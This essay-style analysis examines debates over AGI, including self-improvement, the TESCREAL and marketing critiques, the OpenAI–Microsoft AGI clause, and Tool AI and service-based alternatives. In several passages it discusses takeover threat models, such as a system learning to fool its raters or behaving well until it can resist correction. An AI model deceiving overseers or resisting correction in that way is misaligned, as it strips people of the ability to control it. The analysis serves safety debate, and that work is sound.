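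Dots illustrate the distinction between capability and power. An agent can do nothing with a bank account until its user connects one, so a person decides whether it has that power. Dots also show how readily people grant it. In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor gave travel booking as an example of a simple task for which nobody had released a useful agent. Agents that spend their users' money are now a mass-market product, whether or not they are reliable enough to be trusted with it.

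None of this directly contradicts the prediction about oversight. Access to an email account gives an agent far less power than control of a hospital would, and companies may be much stricter where mistakes do more harm. Each agent also has little power on its own, but agents acting for millions of users have a lot in total, particularly if they run on the same model and share its faults, and no individual user decides how much power they have together.

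### Self-improving AI and the authors' later views

Narayanan and Kapoor have always made an exception for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In 2025 they doubted that it would make progress arbitrarily fast, because research also needs computing power, real-world data and a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas. But they acknowledged that they could be wrong and that its effects might then be abrupt, and they said the world should have early warning of it.

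An announcement of AGI would not provide that warning. A system might automate most AI research while remaining poor at many things an ordinary adult does, or it might match an ordinary adult at nearly everything but be a mediocre researcher. AGI and self-improvement could therefore happen years apart, although the first is commonly expected to set off the second.

In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan separates four developments that people tend to conflate: self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies the others. Even an AI that improved itself rapidly would have to test a cancer treatment on patients, which can take 10 to 15 years, and no intelligence could forecast the exact weather a year ahead. These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence would transform medicine overnight. They apply less to computer security,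 where an attacker can find out within seconds whether an attack has worked.

Self-improvement is not a perfectly observable milestone either. A company that says its AI built its own successor might mean a program tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the ones that helped, which researchers have automated for years. Or it might mean the AI can replace the ideas of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. To tell which, someone would have to measure what the system contributed. Narayanan and Kapoor have founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani that intends to do this regularly (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). In the organisation's first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced.

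The exception matters more than its small place in the 2025 argument suggests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. Slow diffusion would then offer little protection, because the system would already be inside an AI company and might be writing its successors' code and designing their training. Its power would depend on one developer's safeguards, which would have to improve as quickly as the models did.

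Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn their claim. *At a glance*, a guide to their own work, still lists "AGI is not a milestone" among their foundational essays, and Narayanan gave an interview in October 2026 that appeared as The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*. He agrees with one version of the claim that AGI is already here, because he thinks today's models could transform the economy over the next couple of decades without improving further. If he is right, the world has passed one possible threshold without much happening, as his argument would predict.

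But the claim now has clearer limits. The keynote defends the "normal technology" view only "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people could keep AI as a tool at any level of capability. Narayanan now expects that, for the foreseeable future, people who use AI will stay ahead of AI systems acting alone, but he allows that this might become impossible in the distant future. Kapoor and colleagues also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and treat alignment as one of several defences that society needs.

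### Sudden and gradual threats

The critique most weakens threat models in which everything changes at once. One is the race for dominance, where the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage. That advantage requires a long lead, or effects so fast that a short lead is enough. In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If the benefits take decades to arrive, that gap matters much less than how well each country uses AI.

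They left military AI out of that analysis, however, and the argument is weakest there. A government can use a new system in its cyber operations without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. Fear of falling behind is enough to start the arms race Gubrud describes, even if no country can gain a decisive lead.

The scenario in which an AI improves itself and overpowers everyone before they can respond also depends on an abrupt change. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely but do not rule it out. For anyone who takes it seriously, the event to watch for is the automation of AI research.

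Misuse needs no general leap in capability, because a single dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, is enough.

The takeover that Ngo and colleagues describe can also develop gradually, because a network could learn to exploit its raters over time and companies could deploy it over many years. Slow deployment would give people more time to notice a problem if the system misbehaved early and visibly, but it would help much less if the system behaved well until it had enough power to resist correction.

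Passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, is the threat model that best fits gradual change. It would happen through diffusion. Narayanan shares some of this worry. He says that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were perfectly aligned. He also warns that people who let agents work as black boxes will gradually give up control. A company could test how much control it has given up by switching off its agents for a week and seeing whether its staff can still do the payroll.

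## The claim that AGI talk is ideology or marketing

If AGI has no agreed meaning and its arrival might change little, it is strange that so much money and attention depend on it. Critics have offered two explanations. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, trace the goal of building AGI to a group of intellectual movements popular in Silicon Valley. Other critics argue that companies use the term to raise money and avoid rules.

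People often say that AGI talk is both ideology and marketing, but the two claims need different evidence. The first depends on what AI developers believe and where those beliefs came from, and the second on what they gain by talking about AGI. Both can be true, since a developer who sincerely believes in AGI can also gain by promoting it.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements and ideas:

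- **Transhumanism** holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example with much longer lives or new senses.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** expects technology, perhaps driven by self-improving AI, to advance faster than people can understand.
- **Cosmism** looks forward to humans merging with machines and spreading through the universe.
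- **Rationalism** is a community, centred on the website LessWrong, that tries to reason and make decisions better.
- **Effective altruism** tries to do as much good as possible, using evidence and reason.
- **Longtermism** treats the effects of our actions on the far future as one of the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres set out their case in a paper that the journal First Monday published in 2024. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of that paper, lists their evidence as the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. (Eugenics is the attempt to "improve" the human population, originally by controlling who has children.) Their argument goes roughly as follows:

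1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism.
2. The other six movements grew out of transhumanism or share many of its ideas and members.
3. People from these movements founded, funded and inspired the companies that set out to build AGI.
4. The movements' ideals, including a eugenic preoccupation with intelligence, therefore drive much of the effort to build AGI.
5. That effort harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while talk of "safety" helps developers escape blame.

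Torres's Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* lists many of the personal links. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, also wrote a "Cosmist Manifesto". Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two existential-risk organisations, was an early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, called a book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but considers the ideologies "no less integral" to the race to build AGI.

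These links are good evidence that the movements influenced the founders of some AI companies, but weaker evidence that the movements still drive the race. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven as a "TESCREAList", which is a loose criterion, and Gebru and Torres themselves acknowledge that many people working on AGI do not hold these views. A better test would be whether companies outside these circles, in China for example, pursue AGI just as hard. If they do, profit and rivalry between states may be enough to explain the race.

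The claim about eugenics needs separate support, because people can abandon the attitudes of those who influenced them. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Gebru and Torres say that racism, ableism and similar attitudes "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI. They quote offensive statements by prominent members and point to the community's interest in IQ. This evidence is damning for the people quoted, but it does not show how common such attitudes are among the thousands of people who work on AI.

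### What critics of the thesis accept and reject

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan finds the label useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

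Brennan argues that Torres wrongly treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will make it a priority, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change.

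Concern about AI killing everyone mostly doesn't depend on a theory about future generations, because eight billion people are alive today and nobody needs such a theory to want to save them. But the theory does matter when the probability is tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is serious but comparable to many other problems. Torres reports Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. If the loss of those possible lives counts too, the same small chance outweighs every problem on Earth today. Brennan replies that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon and don't rely on such tiny probabilities. A threat model that did rely on them would be open to Torres's criticism.

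Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on the ideological origins of AGI's proponents. Engineers can test a system properly only if they know what people should and should not use it for, and a system meant to do everything has no such specification. They conclude that developers should build well-scoped systems. Their argument also supports many threat models, because a system that nobody can test thoroughly is more likely to behave in ways its developers did not intend.

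### AGI as a sales pitch

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say that the term helps executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in investment. Much of their evidence consists of statements by people with something to gain. Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said that "AGI is coming very, very soon" at the January 2025 launch of Stargate, a project to build AI infrastructure. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, dismissed worries about AI's carbon emissions, saying that AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives had just passed. Their support for this claim is weaker, since legislators can oppose regulation for many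 reasons.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, described in 2025 how talk of AGI sustains investment. Building larger models takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, which a few companies control. If AGI always seems close, investors have a reason to pay for still larger models, and those companies become more dominant. AI Now also complains that earlier technology companies at least had to say how a product would solve a social problem, whereas AGI's promoters can just say that it will do so by being intelligent.

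AI Now cites the Strategic Computing Initiative as a historical warning. This Reagan administration programme spent a billion dollars of public money in the 1980s. Its supporters promised military advantages and feared that Japan would dominate AI, but the programme failed to meet its own goals. The comparison shows that governments can fall for this kind of pitch, but it is weaker evidence that the current pitch is wrong. AI Now also cited scholars who believe that large models can only reflect and remix what people have already created, a view that is hard to reconcile with AI's proofs of open conjectures in 2026. The proofs don't undermine AI Now's argument about investment, because a company can exaggerate a product that is improving quickly.

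*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) attributes the lasting excitement about AGI to "deep hype", which it distinguishes from ordinary hype. Ordinary hype creates a rush to invest before an opportunity disappears, and disappointment often follows. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite point in the future, so nobody can check the promise now. Uncertainty about what AGI is, what it will do and when it will arrive helps to keep investors interested. Promoters of such a vague technology can change the promise, whereas everyone can see when a drug with a definite purpose, like insulin, has failed.

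This describes part of the record well, but many AGI forecasts were not about a distant future. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Musk had predicted AGI as soon as 2025 or 2026 and that Schmidt had predicted it within three to five years. People could check these forecasts if "AGI" had a fixed meaning. The forecasts are probably hard to refute more because the word is vague than because the dates are far off.

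The journalist Will Douglas Heaven argued in MIT Technology Review in October 2025 that the myth of AGI closely resembles a conspiracy theory, perhaps the most important one of our time. Guillaud (2025), in *Intelligence artificielle générale*, summarises the features that Heaven looks for in a conspiracy theory:

- a scheme flexible enough for belief to survive when events do not go as planned;
- the promise of a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering hidden truths;
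- the hope of being saved from the horrors of this world.

Heaven thinks AGI has nearly all the listed features of a conspiracy theory. The idea is certainly flexible, since forecasters have changed their dates and definitions. But large engineering projects miss deadlines too, so changed dates don't show that AGI is imaginary. The list also leaves out a secret plot, which most people would consider essential to a conspiracy theory, and AI companies announce their plans publicly. The comparison is a fair warning about how some people believe in AGI, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because people can believe true things in the same way.

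### The clause in the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is the best evidence that commercial interests affected how the word "AGI" was used. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The $100 billion definition came from a later agreement, under which OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to.

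Under the clause, OpenAI could free itself from obligations by declaring AGI, while Microsoft would benefit if OpenAI never did. Goldman reports that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, pushed to remove the clause. According to Wired, people inside OpenAI also debated whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress would make it harder for the company to declare AGI. If so, the contract affected research decisions as well as publicity.

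In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, CNBC asked Sam Altman whether the model brought the world closer to AGI. "I think it's not a super useful term," he replied, according to Newsio (2025), which republished the report. In January he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also been dismissive of companies that declare they have reached an AGI milestone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*.

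Yet in October the two companies signed a new agreement that still relied heavily on the term. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep certain exclusive rights until AGI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts verified that AGI had arrived. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032, even after AGI. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged.

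Two months later, the payments were no longer tied to AGI. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) said it would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft published the same terms, and neither company mentioned AGI in the announcement. But Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude from the quoted wording that the clause no longer exists.

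This history supports Hanna and Bender's claim that definitions of AGI tend to suit the finances of whoever writes them. It also complicates the idea that AI companies always profit from saying AGI is near, because Microsoft stood to lose from it. When Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, his opinion could no longer affect these payments, but his statement did accompany a product launch.

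### What a claim's origin can show

A belief can have a disreputable origin and still be true, so rejecting it merely because of its origin is a mistake, which philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*. But origins do matter when the only reason to believe something is that somebody said it. Listeners then have to ask whether that person would have said it even if it were false.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of AI will exist within three years, and a company announces that it will. If the company would be 90% likely to say so whether or not it was true, because investors like to hear it, your estimate should stay at 20%. If the announcement instead came from an expert who would be 90% likely to make it if it were true, but only 10% likely if it were false, your estimate should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

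In this example, the company's self-interest makes its claim worthless as evidence, but it does not push the estimate below 20%. Critics go too far when they conclude that the claim is false because companies profit from making it. Real companies are harder to assess because they are also well informed, having seen models that the public has not.

A threat model may include the premise that AI able to do most human work will arrive within a few years, leaving little time to prepare. If the writer's only support for this is executives' predictions, the marketing critique is very damaging. Altman suggested in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025, and by August 2025 he was questioning the term. The premise then needs other support, such as measured progress on difficult tasks or forecasts by researchers with less to gain. Grace and colleagues' survey offers some support, though its averaged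 forecasts put a 50% chance of such AI decades away. The writer could also drop the date, since Ngo and colleagues' argument still works while allowing for "years or decades".

However, a company's forecast can still be right. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" could arrive by 2027, and the abilities he described included proving unsolved theorems. AI systems were doing that by 2026. His forecast as a whole is still unresolved, but anyone who dismissed this part as marketing was wrong.

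A premise that rests on published experiments is much less vulnerable to this charge. One example is Ngo and colleagues' premise that a system can learn to fool its human raters, as the simulated claw did. Ngo has worked at OpenAI and may have various views about the far future, but neither affects the experiment's result. Other researchers can train a similar system and see what it does.

Money and ideology can still distort experimental research. Companies choose which experiments to run and which results to publish, and frightening results attract more attention than dull ones. Outsiders therefore need to repeat the experiments and look for cases where the behaviour does not appear. They should also separate a result from the conclusions people draw from it. The claw shows that this kind of deception can happen in a simulation, but not whether a far more capable system would deceive its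 developers in the same way. Readers can judge the arguments about that without trusting whoever makes them.

### Who gains from warnings and who gains from reassurance

Some critics apply the marketing argument to warnings about AI as well as to promises. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption diverts attention from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) objects to technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. AI Now adds that warnings of extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the idea that the United States must develop them before China does.

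A company can benefit from saying that its product might end the world, because this implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. But Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describing the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed. This is hard to reconcile with the TESCREAL thesis, which attributes the fears to movements that helped create the companies. If Torres is right about that history, the industry may have spread the fears, but it did not invent them. People who have left the industry also share some of them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that systems smarter than any human would be dangerous "whatever you call this".

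Reassurance about AI can be as profitable as warnings. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, believes that Altman called AGI "not a useful term" to avoid regulation while OpenAI continued to build more powerful models. He compares this to a cocaine dealer saying it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Tegmark can't know Altman's motives, and Altman had a reasonable point about the definition, but a company that wants to avoid rules about AGI would benefit if nobody could define it. Andreessen, who invests in technology companies, considers catastrophe very unlikely and calls the development of AI "a moral obligation". If profit is a reason to suspect warnings about AI, it is also a reason to suspect his optimism.

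Hype and ideology may also make some threat models more plausible. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that stories about a future technology can help bring it into existence by attracting the money to build it. Investors who believe AGI is near pay for the data centres that developers use to train more capable systems, so an exaggerated forecast can become less exaggerated over time. And if Gebru and Torres are right that some leaders of the field see a risk of extinction but think the possible benefits are worth it, those leaders are unlikely to stop when they see signs of danger. Shah wants every threat model to explain how people would come to build a dangerous system, and hype and ideology would be part of that explanation.

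## Proposals to abandon AGI as a research target

If the idea of AGI is unclear and mostly helps companies raise money, researchers might do better to aim for something else. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals at once, while Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that learn quickly and specialise. The physicist Anthony Aguirre opposes the pursuit of AGI for a different reason. He thinks companies probably can build it, and wants governments to stop them because it would be dangerous. A new target matters for threat models only if it leads researchers to build different systems, because the same systems would be just as dangerous under another name.

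### Six traps for researchers

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the pursuit of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals. They describe six traps that they think it aggravates:

1. *Illusion of consensus.* People use the same word and assume that they share a goal. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher and one of the paper's authors, gave an example in an interview with Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* When Masayoshi Son promised AGI at the launch of Stargate, she wondered what his listeners thought he meant.
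2. *Supercharging bad science.* Vague goals lead to claims that nobody can test. Some researchers, for instance, presented a model's ability to connect objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without establishing that it had much to do with human imagination.
3. *Presuming value-neutrality.* Researchers treat a choice about values as a technical matter. The example here is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which looks like pure mathematics. But to call an ability intelligent is partly to say that it is worth having, as with "healthy".
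4. *Goal lottery.* Luck or incentives decide which goals a field adopts. Researchers compete for the top score on popular tests because it brings them money and reputation, even when the score is a poor guide to how a model performs in real use.
5. *Generality debt.* Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The name comes from "technical debt", the extra work that programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts now. One example is the "holistic" test of AI ability, which is often a collection of unrelated tasks that may not match what users need.
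6. *Normalized exclusion.* Developers leave out people and disciplines that should help to set goals. Facial recognition software used by large technology companies mistook Black people for gorillas in 2015, and the problem persisted more than eight years later.

The trap about bad science partly concerns the difference between exploring and confirming. Exploring means trying things to see what happens, while confirming a hypothesis requires saying beforehand which result would count against it. A team that builds a model, finds that it passes a reasoning test, and announces a step towards AGI is presenting exploration as confirmation. AGI is so vague that almost any improvement counts as a step towards it, so no result could have counted against the team's hypothesis. Eryk Salvaggio, another co-author, told Hendrix that AI developers tend to ask whether a system works, when a scientist would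 also ask whether it works for the expected reason.

The paper's weakness is that most of these problems also occur in work unrelated to AGI. A program that labels photographs is very narrow AI, and it still failed the people its developers had overlooked. Borhane Blili-Hamelin accepted in the same interview that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI, but said that the term's vagueness makes them worse. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with examples rather than measurements. Someone could check whether papers that mention AGI state their hypotheses less clearly than other papers about similar models.

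The evidence is better on who gets to take part in AGI research. Developers pursue AGI mostly by training ever larger models, and even the best universities have only a fraction of the big companies' computing power. When researchers measure success by progress towards AGI, they therefore leave most of the decisions to a few firms.

### Why not just define AGI better?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state their goals in highly specific language, because a vague goal benefits insiders, who decide what to build while everyone else imagines something different. The field should also pursue many goals by many methods, which would mean spreading computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. And it should let more people help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, and the workers who label training data. Margaret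 Mitchell used to work on assistive technology, where the aim is to help a particular person do something and progress towards AGI is not a measure of success.

The paper gives three reasons for rejecting the obvious alternative, which is to keep AGI as the goal and define it properly. It concedes that Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI may avoid some of the traps.

One argument for abandoning AGI as a research target is that people like it as a goal because it unites the field behind a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. This is a good argument against making AGI the only goal, but a weak one against pursuing it at all, since a field with many goals has room for some laboratories that want to build AGI.

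Another argument is that the words "intelligence" and "general" imply benefits everywhere, so people will attach their own hopes and fears to AGI however carefully researchers define it. Events have supported this. Hendrycks and colleagues published a measurable definition in 2025, and a year later two executives announced that AGI had arrived without using that definition or any other.

The last reason is that if the field needs one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit people. But people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about intelligence, so this goal could also create an illusion of consensus. The paper answers that democratic procedures exist for handling such disagreements, and that researchers already know how to test whether a tool helps its intended patients or customers. Those tests work for a particular tool, but nobody has a comparable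 test for whether a whole field benefits humanity.

Many researchers seem to share the priorities behind this proposal. In the AAAI survey that found widespread doubt about scaling, 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI, which 23% preferred, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The survey was part of a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

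The 77% result shows that AGI is not the first priority for most of the researchers who answered, which is different from wanting to abandon it. The two options are compatible, because someone can want to build AGI and insist on acceptable risks. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions about, so fewer than 475 people may have answered the question about AGI. AAAI (2025) warns in its chapter on robots and other embodied AI that only 31% chose that topic and that this group was self-selected. About two thirds of the respondents to the whole survey were academics, whereas companies do most of the work towards AGI.

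Specific goals are not necessarily safer. "Automate AI research" and "find exploitable flaws in any software" are both much more specific than AGI, and a system that achieved either could be very dangerous. The recommendations would make such goals easier to notice and debate but would not rule them out.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a research target with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to beat humans at any human task and can also learn useful tasks beyond human reach. The system does not need all its skills at the start. They measure progress by how quickly it acquires new ones.

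They chose learning speed as the measure because they think a good target has to be feasible, consistent and assessable. They reject OpenAI's charter definition as impossible to assess, since a tester would have to check a list of jobs that never stops growing. Learning speed seems to avoid this problem because one number can replace the list.

But a tester has to choose what to teach a system before timing how fast it learns. A system that needs an hour to learn bookkeeping and 1,000 hours to learn plumbing is fast or slow depending on how much each trade counts, so adaptability depends on the choice of tasks, as generality does in Majumdar's definition. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the choice to tasks with "utility", but deliberately leave others to define the word. They also set no time limit, so it is unclear whether a system that needed a century to learn plumbing would count.

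Besides the argument from finite energy, they support specialisation with evidence from biology and economics. An organism that can live in many environments never has the ideal traits for any one of them, and a firm that falls behind its competitors disappears. They expect AI systems to face the same pressure.

Despite this preference for specialists, they allow that one system might do many things well if it specialises internally, and they point to models that send each query to a different subset of their parameters. A single product that answered questions about law, proteins and laundry could satisfy them if it was built that way. Their disagreement with companies that pursue AGI is therefore more about how to design a system than about how much it should be able to do.

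They also think that language models that produce text one piece at a time are unreliable over long stretches, because errors build up. In LeCun's version of the argument, if each step goes wrong with probability e, the chance that n steps are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a sequence of 100 steps is entirely correct only about 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so a system that checks its work can do much better. They prefer world models, which let a system predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly.

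Replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the research target should not reassure anyone worried about AI takeover. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* divides the case for concern into four premises: people will build AI much more intelligent than humans, it will act autonomously in pursuit of large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with ours, and such systems will gain control of humanity's future. The argument requires systems that outperform people at the tasks people rely on to keep control, and Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence could learn all of these tasks.

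The proposed target is therefore as broad as most threat models require. It is less clear how far above human level a system would have to be. Ngo's strongest scenario involves systems that outperform all of humanity working together, and a system could beat the best individual at every task without outperforming humanity as a whole. The definition also does not imply autonomy or bad goals, though a system that plans with a world model would be better suited to pursuing long-term goals than one whose errors build up after a hundred steps.

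The emphasis on learning complicates safety testing. Developers test what a model can do before they release it, but a model whose main strength is learning might fail a hacking test before release and pass it after a few days of practice. Testers would need to measure how quickly the model could acquire a dangerous skill and how much it could practise without anybody noticing.

### Aguirre's case for tools

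Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects to AGI on safety grounds. He describes AGI as a combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (the range of tasks a system can perform and adapt to), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In his view, this combination makes people effective, and a machine with high levels of all three could replace them completely. He wants companies to build what he calls Tool AI, systems that lack at least one of these properties.

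| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No |
| A small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | No | No | Yes |
| An expert system that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of these properties and thinks those with two need much more care. He accepts that tools can be dangerous, but a chainsaw that can kill its owner is a different sort of danger from a pet tiger. He would also put an expert virology system under stricter rules, even if it were narrow and passive.

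Aguirre requires Tool AI to stay under meaningful human control, which means that people make the important decisions themselves and any autonomous component comes with a guarantee. The guarantee is a number, such as the probability that the system will go outside its limits, together with good reasons to believe that number. Engineers already provide such guarantees for other technologies where a failure can kill people. The best guarantee would be a mathematical proof that a person can always shut the system down. Such proofs are feasible today for short programs and simple properties, but not for a large neural network.

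To enforce this, Aguirre wants legal limits on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Developers would be liable for harm even without proof of fault if their system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence. They could escape this strict liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could control it. It is much easier to check whether a company has exceeded a computing limit than whether its system is AGI. But he acknowledges that the limits will get harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and may matter less as training methods improve.

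Aguirre and Goldfeder et al. both recommend specialised systems but disagree about what will happen if nobody intervenes. If specialists always beat generalists, companies will lose interest in general systems and no law is necessary. Aguirre instead thinks companies want general, autonomous systems because these could replace whole workers. So far, the market looks more like what Aguirre describes. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse each handle many kinds of errand, and millions of people have chosen to use such agents. As recently as March 2025, Aguirre wrote that autonomy lagged behind generality and intelligence.

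Aguirre raises the most serious difficulty with his proposal in a note. Greatly increasing any of the three properties tends to increase the others, and it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. For example, the table includes an expert system that only answers questions. A programmer could turn it into an agent, without changing the system itself, by writing a short script that prompts it for the next step, carries out the answer in a web browser, and returns the result to it. Aguirre suggests training models to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what action to take. Either would make them less useful for ordinary work, so competitors that skipped this training would have an advantage.

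Abandoning AGI would also mean losing some benefits. Aguirre expects AI tools to provide almost everything people want from AI, because scientists can use them to work much faster. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer, but thinks the delay is worth it because people can still build AGI later if they learn to do so safely.

### One broad system or many services

Whether specialized systems are safer than one general system is an older question. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI would consist of many services, each doing a particular kind of task, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Some would do AI research and build new services on request. AI as a whole could then improve rapidly, as research sped up further research, without any single agent rewriting its own program.

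Drexler gives translation as an example of a safe service. An excellent translation system might need extensive knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its task ends when it has produced the translated text, so acquiring money or avoiding shutdown would not help with the task. Its developers can also separate building it from using it. The version that customers use does not change itself, so testers can examine a stable system. Other services can check its work, and they have no built-in incentive to hide its mistakes.

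Drexler argues that there is little reason to build a single general agent, because AI services could already do anything it could do. Classic stories of AI takeover, in his view, assume that someone will build such an agent because it is so useful. He also expects people to keep strategic decisions for themselves. A machine may have to act in milliseconds in a battle or a financial market, but a government deciding its long-term policy has time to weigh an AI's advice.

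Drexler writes that the "C" in his acronym CAIS "is effectively equivalent to the 'G' in AGI", and that broad, integrated services would themselves be general AI. He also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. Criminals could misuse the services, somebody could ask them to build a dangerous agent, and linked services might begin to behave like an agent that nobody intended to create.

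Ngo doubts that collections of specialised systems will reach advanced capabilities before general systems do. He distinguishes two approaches to building capable AI, which he treats as ends of a spectrum. In the task-based approach, developers train a system separately for each task, much as engineers had to design a separate appliance for each use of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, a system acquires broad skills from some tasks and applies them to others with little or no further training. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, was trained only to predict the next word, but did well on several language tasks it had not been trained for.

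Ngo's main argument is that some jobs offer too few examples to train a system on them directly. Developers can collect millions of examples of driving, so the task-based approach should work well for cars. But there are few chief executives, and each one's decisions depend on the industry, the rivals, the staff and the next few decades of politics, so nobody can gather or simulate enough examples of that job. Ngo therefore expects developers to build systems that generalise well enough to run a company before they could train a specialist to do it.

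Developments since then have mostly supported Ngo's view. GPT-6 Astra can do advanced mathematics, solve unfamiliar puzzles and operate a computer, and OpenAI did not build a separate system for each. But Drexler's point that a system with broad knowledge can have a narrow task still holds, as when a company uses a general model only to translate documents. Unlike a purpose-built translator, which never learned to hack a server, the general model may well be able to, and only its instructions and lack of access prevent it. Anyone who stole the general model would therefore get all of its capabilities rather than just a translator.

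### Four programs and a planner

Suppose an online shop uses four narrow programs. One writes and answers email, one makes payments, one finds and fixes faults in the shop's software, and one rents and sets up servers. None can do another's job. The owner then adds a planner, which takes an instruction in plain English, divides it into steps and gives each step to one of the programs.

Whether the combined system is general depends on the planner and on which meaning of generality is in question.

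| Version of the system | Tasks it performs | Tasks it can learn | All possible tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner follows a fixed list of steps | A few | None | No |
| The planner makes up its own steps | Many combinations of the four jobs | New combinations of the same jobs | No |
| The planner can also order new programs from an AI developer service | Many, and growing | A wide range | No |

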